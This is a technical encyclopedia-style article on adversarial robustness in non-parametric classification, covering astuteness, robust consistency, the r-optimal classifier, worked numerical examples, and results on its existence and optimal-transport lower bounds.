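# Robust consistency and the robust Bayes-optimal classifier in non-parametric learning

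## Basic notions of accuracy, robustness and consistency

Robust consistency is a property of learning rules in statistical classification. A learning rule is a procedure that turns labelled examples into a classifier, a function that assigns a label to every possible input. The rule is consistent if the accuracy of its classifiers approaches the best possible as the number of examples grows. It is robustly consistent if its classifiers also approach the best possible result on a stricter score, which counts an answer as correct only if no small change to the input would make it wrong.

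The stricter score matters because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to mislead a trained classifier. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2018) gives the example of a stop sign, defaced too slightly for people to notice, that an autonomous vehicle classifies as a yield sign. The attacker has full knowledge of the classifier and its training data and can change the test input, but cannot interfere with training. The theory concerns how well any classifier could do against such an attacker, and which learning rules reach that level.

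### Accuracy and the Bayes classifier

Training examples and test cases are independent draws from the same distribution over pairs (x, y), where the input x is a point in a metric space and the label y is +1 or −1. This distribution is determined by how often each input occurs and by the function η(x), the probability that an input x has label +1. When η(x) is 0 or 1, the input determines the label. Otherwise, the same input can have either label, so no classifier can always be right.

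The accuracy of a classifier f is the probability that f(x) = y. At a given x, the prediction +1 is right with probability η(x) and −1 with probability 1 − η(x). The Bayes classifier always makes the more probable prediction, +1 where η(x) ≥ 1/2 and −1 elsewhere, so no classifier is more accurate. Its error rate, the Bayes error, is the average of min(η(x), 1 − η(x)) over the inputs. A classifier that predicts differently at x raises the probability of error there by |2η(x) − 1|, which grows as η(x) moves away from 1/2.

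*A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* (Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, 1996) illustrates this with the problem of predicting whether a student will pass a course based only on x, the hours of study per week. The probability of passing is η(x) = x/(c + x) for some constant c > 0, so the Bayes classifier predicts a pass when x ≥ c. It errs about 31% of the time if study hours are uniformly distributed between 0 and 4c, and half the time if every student studies exactly c hours.

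In practice nobody knows η, and the learning rule has only a sample of n examples. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) defines a rule as consistent if, for every distribution, every tolerance ε and every failure probability δ, there is a sample size N such that, for n ≥ N, the rule's classifier comes within ε of the Bayes classifier's accuracy with probability at least 1 − δ. Textbooks call this universal consistency, because it covers all distributions. N may depend on the distribution, and no rule has a guaranteed convergence rate that holds for all distributions.

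Universal consistency covers some strange distributions. Devroye and colleagues describe one that half the time draws x uniformly from the interval [0, 1], and otherwise picks a rational number in it. The label is +1 exactly when x is rational. The Bayes classifier has zero error, and the error of the rule that copies the label of the nearest training example converges to zero. But every interval, however short, contains both rational and irrational numbers, so an arbitrarily small shift of any input can change the Bayes classifier's prediction.

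### Robustness, astuteness and robust error

A classifier f is robust at x with radius r if f(x') = f(x) for every x' within distance r of x. The robustness radius of f at x is the distance from x to the nearest input that f labels differently. Wang and colleagues point out that only a constant classifier can have a large robustness radius everywhere, because any classifier that uses both labels has a boundary between them, and points next to the boundary have a radius close to zero. Robustness is therefore usually required only at inputs that the distribution produces.

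Robustness alone ignores correctness, since a constant classifier is robust everywhere and may be wrong half the time. Astuteness combines the two. The astuteness of f at radius r is

A_r(f) = P[ f(x') = y for every x' within distance r of x ],

and the robust error is L_r(f) = 1 − A_r(f), which much of the literature calls adversarial risk. At r = 0 these are the ordinary accuracy and the ordinary error. As r grows, astuteness can only stay level or fall. The robust error is the ordinary error plus the probability that f is right at x and wrong somewhere within r of it.

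Suppose inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with η(x) = 0.1 below 0.5 and η(x) = 0.9 from 0.5 upward. The Bayes classifier is a threshold at 0.5, with accuracy 0.9. At r = 0.1 it is not robust for inputs between 0.4 and 0.6, a fifth of the total. It classifies 90% of the rest correctly, so its astuteness is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The robust error of 0.28 consists of 0.10 from misclassified inputs and 0.18 from correctly classified inputs that an adversary can push across the threshold.

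For radii up to 0.5, this threshold has astuteness 0.9(1 − 2r). A classifier that always predicts +1 has astuteness 0.5 at every radius, so it is more astute than the threshold when r exceeds 2/9. The most accurate classifier is not always the most astute. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term r-optimal classifier for a classifier with the greatest astuteness at radius r.

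Astuteness also depends on what a classifier predicts where there are no data. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over the interval, except between 0.35 and 0.65, where there are none. Thresholds at 0.5 and 0.36 then both have accuracy 0.9. At r = 0.1, the threshold at 0.5 also has astuteness 0.9, but the one at 0.36 has astuteness of only about 0.78, because an adversary can move any input between 0.26 and 0.35 across it.

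Astuteness is harder to measure than accuracy. Accuracy can be measured by counting correct answers on fresh examples, but astuteness requires a proof, for each example, that no point within r receives the wrong label. Wang and colleagues approximate astuteness in their experiments by running standard attacks. These attacks can miss points that are labelled wrongly, so the estimate can be too high but never too low.

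These definitions differ slightly between papers. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri use closed balls, so the adversary can move an input by exactly r. Wang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues require a robustness radius of at least r, which amounts to using an open ball. Similarly, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri call a distribution r-separated if differently labelled inputs are more than 2r apart, while Yang and colleagues require a distance of at least 2r. Closed balls need the strict inequality because, at a distance of exactly 2r, the adversary can move inputs from both classes to the midpoint.

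### Non-parametric rules as weighted votes

A parametric method, such as a linear classifier or a neural network of a given size, fixes the form of the classifier in advance and fits its parameters to the data. If the Bayes classifier is not linear, no amount of data will bring a linear classifier up to its accuracy. A non-parametric method does not fix the form. It predicts from the training points near the input, so its classifiers can become more complex as data accumulate. Examples include nearest neighbours, kernel classifiers, decision trees and random forests. Yang and colleagues note that people typically apply these methods to dense data in fairly low dimensions, and that many of them have no gradients, so the usual gradient-based attacks on neural networks do not apply to them.

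Many of these methods are weight functions, which classify an input by a weighted vote of the training labels. Given training examples (x_1, y_1), …, (x_n, y_n) and an input x, the method computes weights w_1(x), …, w_n(x) between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. The weights may depend on the training inputs but not on the training labels. The prediction is +1 if Σ_i w_i(x) y_i > 0 and −1 otherwise. This sum estimates the average label at x, which is 2η(x) − 1, from nearby examples, and its sign estimates the Bayes label.

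For k-nearest neighbours, w_i(x) = 1/k_n if x_i is among the k_n training inputs closest to x, and 0 otherwise. The number of neighbours k_n may change with the sample size n.

A kernel classifier uses a function K, usually one that decreases with distance, and a bandwidth h_n that sets the scale:

w_i(x) = K(dist(x, x_i)/h_n) / Σ_j K(dist(x, x_j)/h_n).

If K(u) is 1 for u ≤ 1 and 0 for u > 1, every training point within h_n of x has an equal vote. With the Gaussian kernel K(u) = exp(−u²), every training point has a vote, but its weight decreases quickly with distance from x.

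A histogram divides the space into cells and takes a majority vote in each. If N(x) training inputs share a cell with x, each of them has weight 1/N(x) and all others have weight 0. The textbook version uses cubes of equal side h_n. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri study a version that starts with one cube around all the data and repeatedly splits any cube with more than k_n points into 2^d equal cubes, where d is the dimension. A cell with no training points gets the label −1. Devroye and colleagues remark that histograms are less accurate near the borders of cells than in the middle, and present kernels as a remedy.

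The choice of k or kernel bandwidth can change the predicted label. For example, suppose the training points on a line are 0.1 with label +1 and 0.4 and 0.5 with label −1, and the point to classify is x = 0.2. The nearest-neighbor prediction is +1 with k = 1 and −1 with k = 3. A Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 0.1 gives a vote of about +0.90, because the point at 0.1 has almost all the weight. With bandwidth 1, the three weights are nearly equal and the vote is about −0.31.

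### Stone's theorem

Nobody knew whether any universally consistent rule existed until 1977, when Charles Stone proved that a weight function is universally consistent if its weights meet three conditions for every distribution of the inputs. In these conditions, X is a new test input and E is the expectation over X and the training sample.

1. There is a constant c such that E[Σ_i w_i(X) u(x_i)] ≤ c·E[u(X)] for every non-negative function u with a finite mean. The weights cannot favour an unusual set of training points so heavily that averages over them grow by more than a constant factor.
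2. For every distance a > 0, the expected total weight on training points farther than a from X tends to 0. In the limit only points close to X have a say.
3. The expected largest weight, E[max_i w_i(X)], tends to 0. No single example decides the vote, so the noise in individual labels averages out.

Devroye and colleagues give the full proof, which uses the total weight on training points with label +1 as an estimate of η(X). The classifier's error exceeds the Bayes error by at most twice the average gap between this estimate and η(X), so it is enough to show that this gap tends to zero. Part of the gap comes from label noise, and the mean square of this part is at most E[max_i w_i(X)], which tends to zero by condition 3. The rest arises because the vote averages η over the training points instead of evaluating it at X. If η is continuous, this part tends to zero by condition 2, since η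 changes little over short distances. If η is not continuous, a continuous function can approximate it arbitrarily closely on average, and condition 1 keeps the approximation error small after weighting.

For nearest neighbours the largest weight is 1/k_n, so condition 3 requires k_n to grow without bound. Condition 2 holds if k_n/n tends to 0, because the k_n-th neighbour then approaches X. *Stone's theorem for distributional regression in Wasserstein distance* (2023) states that these two requirements are both necessary and sufficient for Stone's conditions. For kernels that are bounded, positive near zero and zero beyond some distance, it gives a similar pair of requirements, that h_n tends to 0 and n·h_n^d tends to infinity. The product n·h_n^d is roughly the number of training points within a bandwidth of a typical input, so the neighbourhood must shrink slowly enough for this number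 to grow without bound. The same two limits make the histogram with equal cubes universally consistent.

The 1-nearest-neighbour classifier violates condition 3 because it always puts all the weight on one example. In the example with the threshold at 0.5, the nearest neighbour's label is, in the limit, an independent draw with the same η. It therefore disagrees with the true label with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, compared with a Bayes error of 0.10. Cover and Hart proved in 1967 that the classifier's limiting error is never more than twice the Bayes error.

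Each of Stone's conditions involves an average over test inputs drawn from the distribution. An adversary chooses the point x' near X after seeing the classifier, and may choose one that the distribution rarely or never produces. The theorem does not bound the errors at such points, and some rules that satisfy its conditions are fragile.

### Three sources of non-robustness

By 2018 there were many attacks and defences, mostly for neural networks, but little agreement on why adversarial examples exist at all. Wang and colleagues asked whether they come from the data themselves or from a shortage of training samples, and proposed a framework modelled on the statistician's division of error into bias and variance. Let f_n be the classifier that a rule learns from n examples. Its distributional robustness at radius r is

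lim E[ P( robustness radius of f_n at x ≥ r ) ] as n → ∞,

which is what remains with unlimited data and plays the part of bias. Finite-sample robustness is the behaviour of the same inner probability at a given n, usually in the form of a bound that holds for most training samples, and corresponds to variance. Algorithmic robustness covers the differences between training methods. The first rule they examined was k-nearest neighbours, whose robustness in the limit depends heavily on how fast k grows.

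Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri list similar possible explanations. Different classes might lie very close together, which they consider implausible for real data. Learning a robust classifier might take more data than learning an accurate one, as earlier work had suggested for certain classifiers. Or the problem might lie in the training algorithms, perhaps because robust classifiers are computationally hard to find.

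The large-sample limit is informative because it rules out a shortage of data as the explanation for low astuteness. One can compare a rule's astuteness in the limit with the greatest astuteness of any classifier on the same distribution. If the greatest astuteness is low, the cause is the distribution. If it is high and the rule stays below it, the cause is the rule, and collecting more examples will not help. The limit does not show how many examples a good rule needs. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) addresses this question by deriving the best achievable rates under smoothness conditions.

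## The most accurate classifier that is also robust within a fixed radius

The Bayes classifier has a simple formula because it predicts the more likely label under η(x) at each input separately. For astuteness, however, a prediction of +1 at x counts only if the classifier also predicts +1 everywhere within r of x, so no input close to x can have an astute prediction of −1. Finding the best classifier therefore involves trade-offs between neighbouring inputs. Yang and colleagues reduced the search for it to choosing two sets of inputs that are far enough apart.

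### From classifiers to separated sets

For a classifier f, let S₊(f) be the set of inputs x such that f predicts +1 at every point within r of x, and let S₋(f) be the same for −1. These are the regions where f is robust. An input outside both regions has points with each prediction within r, so an adversary can make f wrong there whatever the true label is. For an input in S₊(f), the answer is right under attack if the label is +1, which has probability η(x). In S₋(f), this probability is 1 − η(x). If P is the distribution of the inputs, the astuteness of f is therefore

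A_r(f) = ∫_{S₊(f)} η(x) dP(x) + ∫_{S₋(f)} (1 − η(x)) dP(x).

Every point u in S₊(f) is more than 2r away from every point v in S₋(f). The classifier f predicts +1 within r of u and −1 within r of v. If u and v were at most 2r apart, their midpoint would be within r of both, so f would have to predict both labels there.

Every classifier thus provides a candidate solution to the following problem:

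maximise ∫_{S₊} η(x) dP(x) + ∫_{S₋} (1 − η(x)) dP(x),

where every point of S₊ must be more than 2r from every point of S₋.

No classifier can have greater astuteness than the maximum of this problem. The r-optimal classifier attains this maximum. It predicts +1 within r of S₊ and −1 within r of S₋, where S₊ and S₋ are a pair of sets that solves the problem (assuming for now that such a pair exists), and it can predict either label elsewhere. The two regions don't overlap, because a point within r of both sets would put the sets within 2r of each other, which the problem does not allow. The classifier is robust on both sets and gives each the intended label, so its astuteness is at least the maximum and therefore equal to it.

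At r = 0 the two sets only have to be disjoint, so the best choice puts each input in the set of its more probable label, which gives the Bayes classifier. At larger radii, some inputs have to stay outside both sets, and the r-optimal classifier is not astute there. Adversarial pruning solves a version of this problem for a finite sample, keeping as many training examples as the separation allows.

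### The role of midpoints

Constructing a classifier from two separated sets requires only the triangle inequality, which holds in every metric space. Proving that robust regions are separated also requires a midpoint between u and v. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) defines a space as having the midpoint property if, for any two points, there is a third whose distance from each is half the distance between them. Every normed space has this property. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) lists further examples, including closed convex subsets of separable Banach spaces. Such subsets include the interval [0, 1] and the box of possible pixel values of an image.

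In Pydi and Jog's example of a space without midpoints, any two different points are at distance 1. At r = 0.6, the adversary cannot move an input, since no other point is within 0.6 of it. The Bayes classifier's astuteness therefore equals its accuracy. But no two points are more than 2r = 1.2 apart, so one of the sets in the separated-sets problem must be empty, and the solution is a constant classifier. The problem's maximum is too low because it excludes pairs of regions that a classifier can have.

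Yang and colleagues point out that any two different vectors of binary features are exactly 1 apart if distance means the largest difference in any coordinate. So before pruning such data, they convert the features to continuous ones with principal component analysis.

### A Bayes classifier with no astuteness

The Bayes classifier can be far from r-optimal. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri show this with an η that oscillates quickly. Let x be uniform on [0, 1] and let

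η(x) = 1/2 + (1/2) sin(4πx/r),

where 2/r is a whole number. (The factor of 1/2 before the sine, which their printed formula lacks, keeps η between 0 and 1.) This function completes a full period over every distance of r/2, so the Bayes classifier changes its prediction every r/4. Its accuracy is 1/2 + 1/π, or about 0.82. But every input has points with the opposite prediction within r, so its astuteness is 0.

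The classifier that always predicts +1 is right half the time, and an adversary cannot change its answer, so its astuteness is 1/2. No classifier does better. Neighbouring robust regions with different labels must be separated by a strip at least 2r wide, which contains at least four full periods of η. The classifier is not robust on this strip, so it loses at least r in astuteness. Starting and ending a region at favourable points of η's oscillation gains at most r/(4π) per region, which is too little to offset the loss.

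Wang and colleagues aimed for a robust learning rule that becomes astute wherever the Bayes classifier is astute. On the distribution in this example, a rule could meet that goal with an astuteness of 0, even though a constant classifier reaches 1/2. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri therefore compare learning rules with the r-optimal classifier instead.

### A narrow interval

A less extreme example shows how the optimum changes with the radius. Let x be uniform on [0, 1], with η(x) = 0.2 on the interval (0.45, 0.55) and η(x) = 0.9 elsewhere. The Bayes classifier predicts −1 on the interval and +1 outside it, so its accuracy is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.89.

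At r = 0.01, the Bayes classifier is robust with label −1 on (0.46, 0.54) and with label +1 outside (0.44, 0.56), so its astuteness is 0.08 × 0.8 + 0.88 × 0.9 = 0.856. A classifier that predicts −1 only on (0.46, 0.54) is robust with label −1 on (0.47, 0.53) and with label +1 outside (0.45, 0.55), so its astuteness is 0.06 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.9 = 0.858. Its accuracy is 0.878, which is lower than the Bayes classifier's, but its astuteness is slightly higher.

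| Predicts −1 on | Accuracy | Astuteness at r = 0.01 | Astuteness at r = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.55), the Bayes classifier | 0.890 | 0.856 | 0.822 |
| (0.46, 0.54) | 0.878 | **0.858** | 0.824 |
| (0.47, 0.53) | 0.866 | 0.846 | 0.826 |
| nowhere | 0.830 | 0.830 | **0.830** |

One can prove that 0.858 is the greatest possible astuteness at r = 0.01 by pairing examples with opposite labels. If an example with label +1 and one with label −1 are at most 2r apart, the adversary can move both to their midpoint, so no classifier is astute at both. Each pair therefore costs every classifier at least one error. The pairs can be chosen as follows:

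- Outside the interval, pair all the −1 examples with +1 examples at the same place. These pairs have a total probability of 0.090.
- In the strips (0.45, 0.47) and (0.53, 0.55), pair the −1 examples with +1 examples 0.02 farther out, which are still available. This adds 0.032.
- Pair the +1 examples inside the interval with −1 examples in (0.47, 0.53), either at the same place or 0.02 farther in. This adds 0.020.

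The total is 0.142, so no classifier has a robust error below 0.142 or an astuteness above 0.858. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) proves that for two equally likely classes, the best pairing gives the exact minimum robust error. Their 2022 paper extends this to classes of unequal size.

### Why the boundary moves

The classifier is not robust within r of any boundary between its two predictions, so moving a boundary moves this whole strip. In the example, the left boundary of the Bayes classifier is at 0.45. Moving it right by a small distance δ makes the classifier robust on an interval of length δ at the strip's left edge, where +1 is correct with probability 0.9. The classifier stops being robust on an interval of the same length at the right edge, where −1 is correct with probability 0.8. Astuteness therefore rises by 0.9δ − 0.8δ = 0.1δ.

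This continues until the boundary reaches 0.46 and the left edge of the strip reaches 0.45. The strip then lies entirely inside the interval, where the labels are less certain and each lost input reduces astuteness by less. Moving the boundary farther reduces astuteness, because the inputs gained at the left edge have label +1 with probability only 0.2. If the labels were equally certain on both sides of the jump, with η at 0.9 and 0.1, every boundary position within r of the jump would give the same astuteness.

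Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, states the general condition for inputs on a line. Let p(x) be the density of the inputs, and let b be a boundary with +1 on its left and −1 on its right. If the densities of both classes are continuous at the edges of the strip, an optimal boundary must satisfy

p(b − r) η(b − r) = p(b + r) (1 − η(b + r)).

The left side is the density of +1 examples at one edge of the strip, and the right side is the density of −1 examples at the other. When r = 0, the equation reduces to η(b) = 1/2 wherever the density is positive. In the narrow-interval example, η jumps at the edge of the interval, so the two sides of the equation switch order there without being equal.

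The density p can move the boundary even if η changes smoothly. García Trillos and Murray (2020), in *Adversarial Classification*, derived an equation for how fast the boundary moves as r grows from zero. If inputs lie on a line, the boundary starts to move towards the side where inputs are rarer. Both labels are about equally likely near the original boundary, so the direction depends on how many inputs lie at each edge of the strip. Under mild conditions, solving the equation with the Bayes classifier as the starting point gives the r-optimal classifier for all sufficiently small r.

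### Why the optimum jumps

The balance condition compares a boundary only with slightly different positions of the same boundary. A classifier that drops a region altogether can still be better. In the narrow-interval example, compare the best classifier that predicts −1 somewhere with the constant +1. For radii below 0.025, it predicts −1 on (0.45 + r, 0.55 − r) and is robust there on a core of width 0.1 − 4r. In this core, −1 is right with probability 0.8 and +1 with probability 0.2, so the core gains 0.6 per unit of width. The two strips have a total width of 4r, and giving them up costs the 0.2 per unit that the constant would have earned. The advantage over the constant is

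0.6(0.1 − 4r) − 0.2(4r) = 0.06 − 3.2r,

which is zero at r = 0.01875. For larger radii, the constant is r-optimal, with accuracy and astuteness both equal to 0.83.

The region disappears abruptly as r increases, so a very small change in the chosen radius can lead to a very different classifier. Just below r = 0.01875, the r-optimal classifier predicts −1 on an interval 0.0625 wide, of which 0.025 is robust core. Just above it, the classifier predicts +1 everywhere. The greatest astuteness changes continuously through this point, but the accuracy of the r-optimal classifier drops from 0.8675 to 0.83.

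Frank gives an example in which η changes smoothly and both effects occur. Inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the densities of the two classes are (1 − x)/3 for +1 and (1 + x)/6 for −1. The Bayes classifier predicts +1 to the left of 1/3. As r grows, the optimal boundary moves right to (1 + r)/3, towards lower density, and its robust error is (2/9)(1 + r)². At r = √(3/2) − 1, or about 0.22, this error reaches 1/3, the same as the error of always predicting +1. For larger radii, always predicting +1 is better, so the −1 region disappears even though the boundary has only reached about 0.41.

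### Correct predictions that the optimum gives up

An r-optimal classifier may misclassify inputs that the Bayes classifier classifies both correctly and robustly. At r = 0.02 in the narrow-interval example, the point x = 0.5 is 0.05 from the edge of the interval, so an adversary cannot move it out. The Bayes classifier predicts −1 there and is right 80% of the time, even under attack, while the r-optimal classifier predicts +1 and is wrong 80% of the time. The r-optimal classifier still has higher astuteness, which is averaged over all inputs, because the loss in the middle of the interval is smaller than the gain from removing the two boundaries. The interval contains 10% of the inputs but nearly half of all examples with label −1, and the r-optimal classifier gets all of these wrong.

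Accuracy can be lost even without label noise. In another of Frank's examples, the label is −1 when |x| is at most 1/4, which covers 10% of the examples, and +1 for all other inputs between −1 and 1. For r of at least 1/8, always predicting +1 is r-optimal, with an accuracy of 0.90. At r = 1/8, a classifier that predicts −1 from −1/8 to 1/8 and +1 elsewhere avoids some of this loss. Its accuracy is 0.95, and its astuteness is the same because the adversary cannot push any +1 example into the interior of that region. This does not work in the noisy example, where a fifth of the examples inside the interval have label +1.

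The optimum can also neglect a rare class when the classes overlap. Suppose 75% of examples have label −1 and the rest have label +1, and each class is normally distributed around its label with standard deviation 1. The adversary can move every −1 example right by r and every +1 example left by r, which shifts the means to −1 + r and 1 − r. Every classifier's robust error is at least the Bayes error for these shifted distributions. For r below 1, a threshold at ln 3/(2(1 − r)) achieves this minimum, because the same shift is the worst attack on a threshold.

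Without an adversary, the threshold is at 0.55. At r = 0.5 it is at 1.10, beyond the average +1 example. Accuracy falls only from 0.873 to 0.852, but the classifier correctly labels just 46% of +1 examples when nobody attacks, down from 67%. If the classes were equally common, the threshold would stay at 0 for every r below 1, as Pydi and Jog proved in 2019, and robustness would not reduce accuracy. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* cites a 2023 result showing that, for such mixtures, unequal class sizes can prevent any single classifier from minimising both the ordinary and the robust error.

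The r-optimal classifier's accuracy is at most m below that of the Bayes classifier, where m is the probability that an input lies within r of a point to which the Bayes classifier gives the other label. This follows because the Bayes classifier's astuteness is at least its accuracy minus m, the r-optimal classifier is at least as astute as the Bayes classifier, and no classifier is more astute than it is accurate. If m is zero, the Bayes classifier is r-optimal. In the narrow-interval example, m = 0.04 at r = 0.01, and the actual loss of accuracy is 0.012. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) uses the way m grows with r, which it calls the margin rate, to choose a radius at which the loss stays small.

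This limit applies to the total, so a particular small region can still disappear. A region remains only if r is small compared with its width. *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Morris and Murray, 2024) proves that, under regularity conditions, r-optimal classifiers converge to the Bayes classifier in Hausdorff distance as r tends to zero. The Hausdorff distance between two sets is the farthest that any point of one lies from the other set, so the effect of a missing region does not depend on how many inputs it contains. In the narrow-interval example, the −1 region reappears once r falls below 0.01875, and its edges then approach 0.45 and 0.55.

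A distribution may have regions of very different widths, and a fixed radius that suits the wide ones can leave the narrow ones without their Bayes label. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) avoids this by letting the required radius vary from input to input, so the most robust classifier keeps the Bayes label at every input in the data.

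## Existence, uniqueness and shape of the optimal robust classifier

The separated-sets problem has infinitely many candidate pairs of sets, and an infinite collection need not have a best member. For example, the values of 1/x² come arbitrarily close to zero, but no x gives zero. Similarly, classifiers could have astuteness arbitrarily close to some limit without any of them reaching it. Statements about the shape of the optimal classifier therefore rely on one existing. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, note that Yang and colleagues and Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri implicitly assume that an r-optimal classifier exists, although their results do not rely on it.

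### Why existence is not automatic

At radius r = 0, the Bayes classifier is always an optimum. At a positive radius, the best label at one point depends on the labels nearby, so an existence proof has to start from a sequence of classifiers whose robust errors approach the smallest possible value and then find a classifier that attains it. Such a sequence may not converge to a classifier. For example, if the nth classifier divides [0, 1] into 2n equal intervals and labels them alternately +1 and −1, the share of +1 predictions in any fixed interval approaches one half as n grows. This limit corresponds to choosing the label at each point at random, which a deterministic classifier cannot do.

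The robust error is a probability, so it is defined only if the set of inputs that an adversary can push into the +1 region is measurable, meaning that the distribution assigns it a probability. If the adversary can move inputs by strictly less than r, this set is a union of open balls, which is open and therefore measurable. If the adversary can move them by exactly r, the balls are closed, and their union may not be a Borel set (one of the standard measurable sets, generated from the open ones) even when the +1 region is. Awasthi and colleagues therefore use a larger family, the universally measurable sets, to which every finite Borel measure can be extended. They prove that enlarging such a set by closed balls gives another universally measurable set. Pydi and Jog instead restrict the adversary to randomised rules, measurable by definition, for moving inputs.

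### Conditions for an optimum

Awasthi and colleagues prove that an r-optimal classifier exists for closed balls in any norm on d-dimensional space, provided that at least one of the two classes has a density. They added the density condition in a correction to the published version. Their proof takes a sequence of +1 regions whose robust errors approach the minimum and enlarges each region by r. The enlarged regions are unions of balls of radius r, so they cannot become arbitrarily fine like the alternating intervals. A subsequence of the enlarged regions therefore converges everywhere except on a set of zero volume, which has probability zero under the class with a density. The points that belong to infinitely many of the corresponding original regions form the +1 region of an r-optimal classifier.

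*The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Bungert, García Trillos and Murray, 2021) proves, using only Borel sets, that an optimal robust classifier exists when the adversary can move each input within an open ball. The theorem covers general metric spaces that have a suitable reference measure. This measure must be positive on every neighbourhood of every point the adversary can reach, and on every set that has positive probability under the input distribution. It must also be locally doubling, which means that doubling the radius of a small ball multiplies its measure by a bounded factor. In d-dimensional space, a suitable measure exists if the inputs have a density or take only finitely many values, so the theorem applies to both typical data distributions and training samples.

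The choice between open and closed balls can matter a great deal for a distribution on a few points. In an example from Bungert and colleagues, four equally likely inputs lie at the corners of a square with side 2r, and neighbouring corners have opposite labels. Open balls of radius r around the corners do not overlap, so a classifier can have zero robust error. Closed balls around neighbouring corners share a point, so no classifier can be correct throughout both balls, and the least robust error is 1/2. When the classes have densities, the choice usually makes no such difference.

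### Robust error as ordinary error plus a perimeter

Bungert and colleagues write the robust error as

L_r(f) = L_0(f) + r · Per_r(f),

where the second term is the probability that f is correct but not robust at x. These inputs lie in a strip along the boundary between the two predictions. If the boundary is smooth and the densities of the classes are continuous, the strip contains −1 examples up to a distance r on one side and +1 examples up to a distance r on the other. The two class densities add up to the density p of all inputs, so for small r the second term is about r times the integral of p along the boundary. Per_r(f) is therefore a kind of perimeter that counts a stretch of boundary more heavily where inputs are common.

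An r-optimal classifier can have some extra ordinary error in exchange for a smaller perimeter. Its boundary therefore tends to be short and to pass through sparse regions, which agrees with García Trillos and Murray's finding that the boundary on a line first moves towards rarer inputs. Any part of the boundary with no data within distance r adds nothing to the perimeter.

The perimeter formula also turns finding the optimum into a convex problem. Let u(x) be a score between 0 and 1, read as the probability of predicting +1 at x. Bungert and colleagues extend the robust error to such scores and show that the robust error of u is the average, over all thresholds t between 0 and 1, of the robust error of the classifier that predicts +1 where u(x) ≥ t. No classifier can have a robust error below the minimum, so if this average equals the minimum, almost all of the thresholded classifiers must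 be r-optimal. This completes their existence proof, because the limit of a sequence of classifiers may be a score like the coin toss, and thresholding that score recovers a classifier. It also follows that, with two classes, randomising the predictions cannot lower the minimum robust error.

### Smooth boundaries, largest and smallest optima

An r-optimal classifier can always be modified, without losing optimality, so that one of its two regions has no details finer than the radius r. Given any classifier, we can relabel as −1 every point of its +1 region that lies in no ball of radius r contained in that region. Inputs at which the classifier was robust with label +1 are unaffected, since the whole ball around each of them keeps its label. The set of inputs at which it is robust with label −1 can only grow. The robust error therefore cannot rise, so an r-optimal classifier remains r-optimal.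 The same argument applies to the −1 region, although the result may be a different classifier.

For Euclidean distance, Bungert and colleagues show that every distribution and every r > 0 has an r-optimal classifier whose boundary is locally the graph of a function with a continuous slope, even if the Bayes classifier has a ragged boundary. Other r-optimal classifiers for the same distribution may be irregular. In the square with open balls, for instance, an r-optimal classifier may label points outside the four balls arbitrarily.

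If two classifiers are r-optimal, then so are the classifier that predicts +1 where both do and the one that predicts +1 where at least one does. This is because, for any two classifiers, the robust errors of these two combinations add up to no more than those of the original pair. By combining optima in this way, Bungert and colleagues obtain a largest and a smallest optimal +1 region, each unique up to sets of measure zero under the reference measure.

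### What an adversary can force

The least robust error also has a formula that does not mention classifiers. Suppose the classes are equally likely, and let P₊ and P₋ be the distributions of their inputs. A coupling of P₊ and P₋ is a way of pairing every +1 example x with a −1 example x' so that all of both distributions is used up. Let a pair cost 0 if x and x' are at most 2r apart and 1 if they are farther apart, and let D_r be the lowest average cost of any coupling. This is an optimal transport problem, which concerns the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, prove that

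min L_r(f) = (1 − D_r)/2,

where the minimum is over all classifiers, and Pydi and Jog give a shorter proof.

One half of the proof shows that no classifier can do better. Let a(x) be 1 if f is robust at x with label +1 and 0 otherwise, and let b(x') be the same for label −1. Since robust regions with different labels are more than 2r apart, a(x) and b(x') can both be 1 only if the pair costs 1. Hence

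a(x) + b(x') ≤ 1 + cost(x, x').

The left side's average over all pairs is P₊(S₊) + P₋(S₋), which is twice the astuteness of f. The right side's average is 1 + D_r under the best coupling, so the astuteness is at most (1 + D_r)/2.

The other half constructs a classifier that reaches this limit, using a standard result called Kantorovich duality. For costs of 0 and 1, this result says that D_r is the largest value of

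P₊(S) − P₋(S enlarged by 2r)

over all sets S. The difference is the part of P₊ in S that is certain to remain without a nearby partner, since only −1 examples within 2r of S can supply one. Take a set S that attains the maximum. Let S₊ be S, and let S₋ be everything more than 2r away from it. These sets satisfy the separation requirement, and the corresponding classifier has astuteness

½ P₊(S) + ½ (1 − P₋(S enlarged by 2r)) = (1 + D_r)/2.

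The formula also describes an attack in which the adversary moves both members of every pair with cost 0 to their midpoint, where the two labels become equally likely. Every classifier is then wrong on half of these examples, which make up a fraction 1 − D_r of the total. The adversary can plan this attack without knowing the classifier, and it still forces every classifier's error to be at least the optimal robust error. Pydi and Jog show more generally that moving individual inputs by at most r is equivalent to replacing each class distribution with another one within r in ∞-Wasserstein distance. This distance is the smallest δ for which one distribution can be turned into the other without moving any mass farther than δ.

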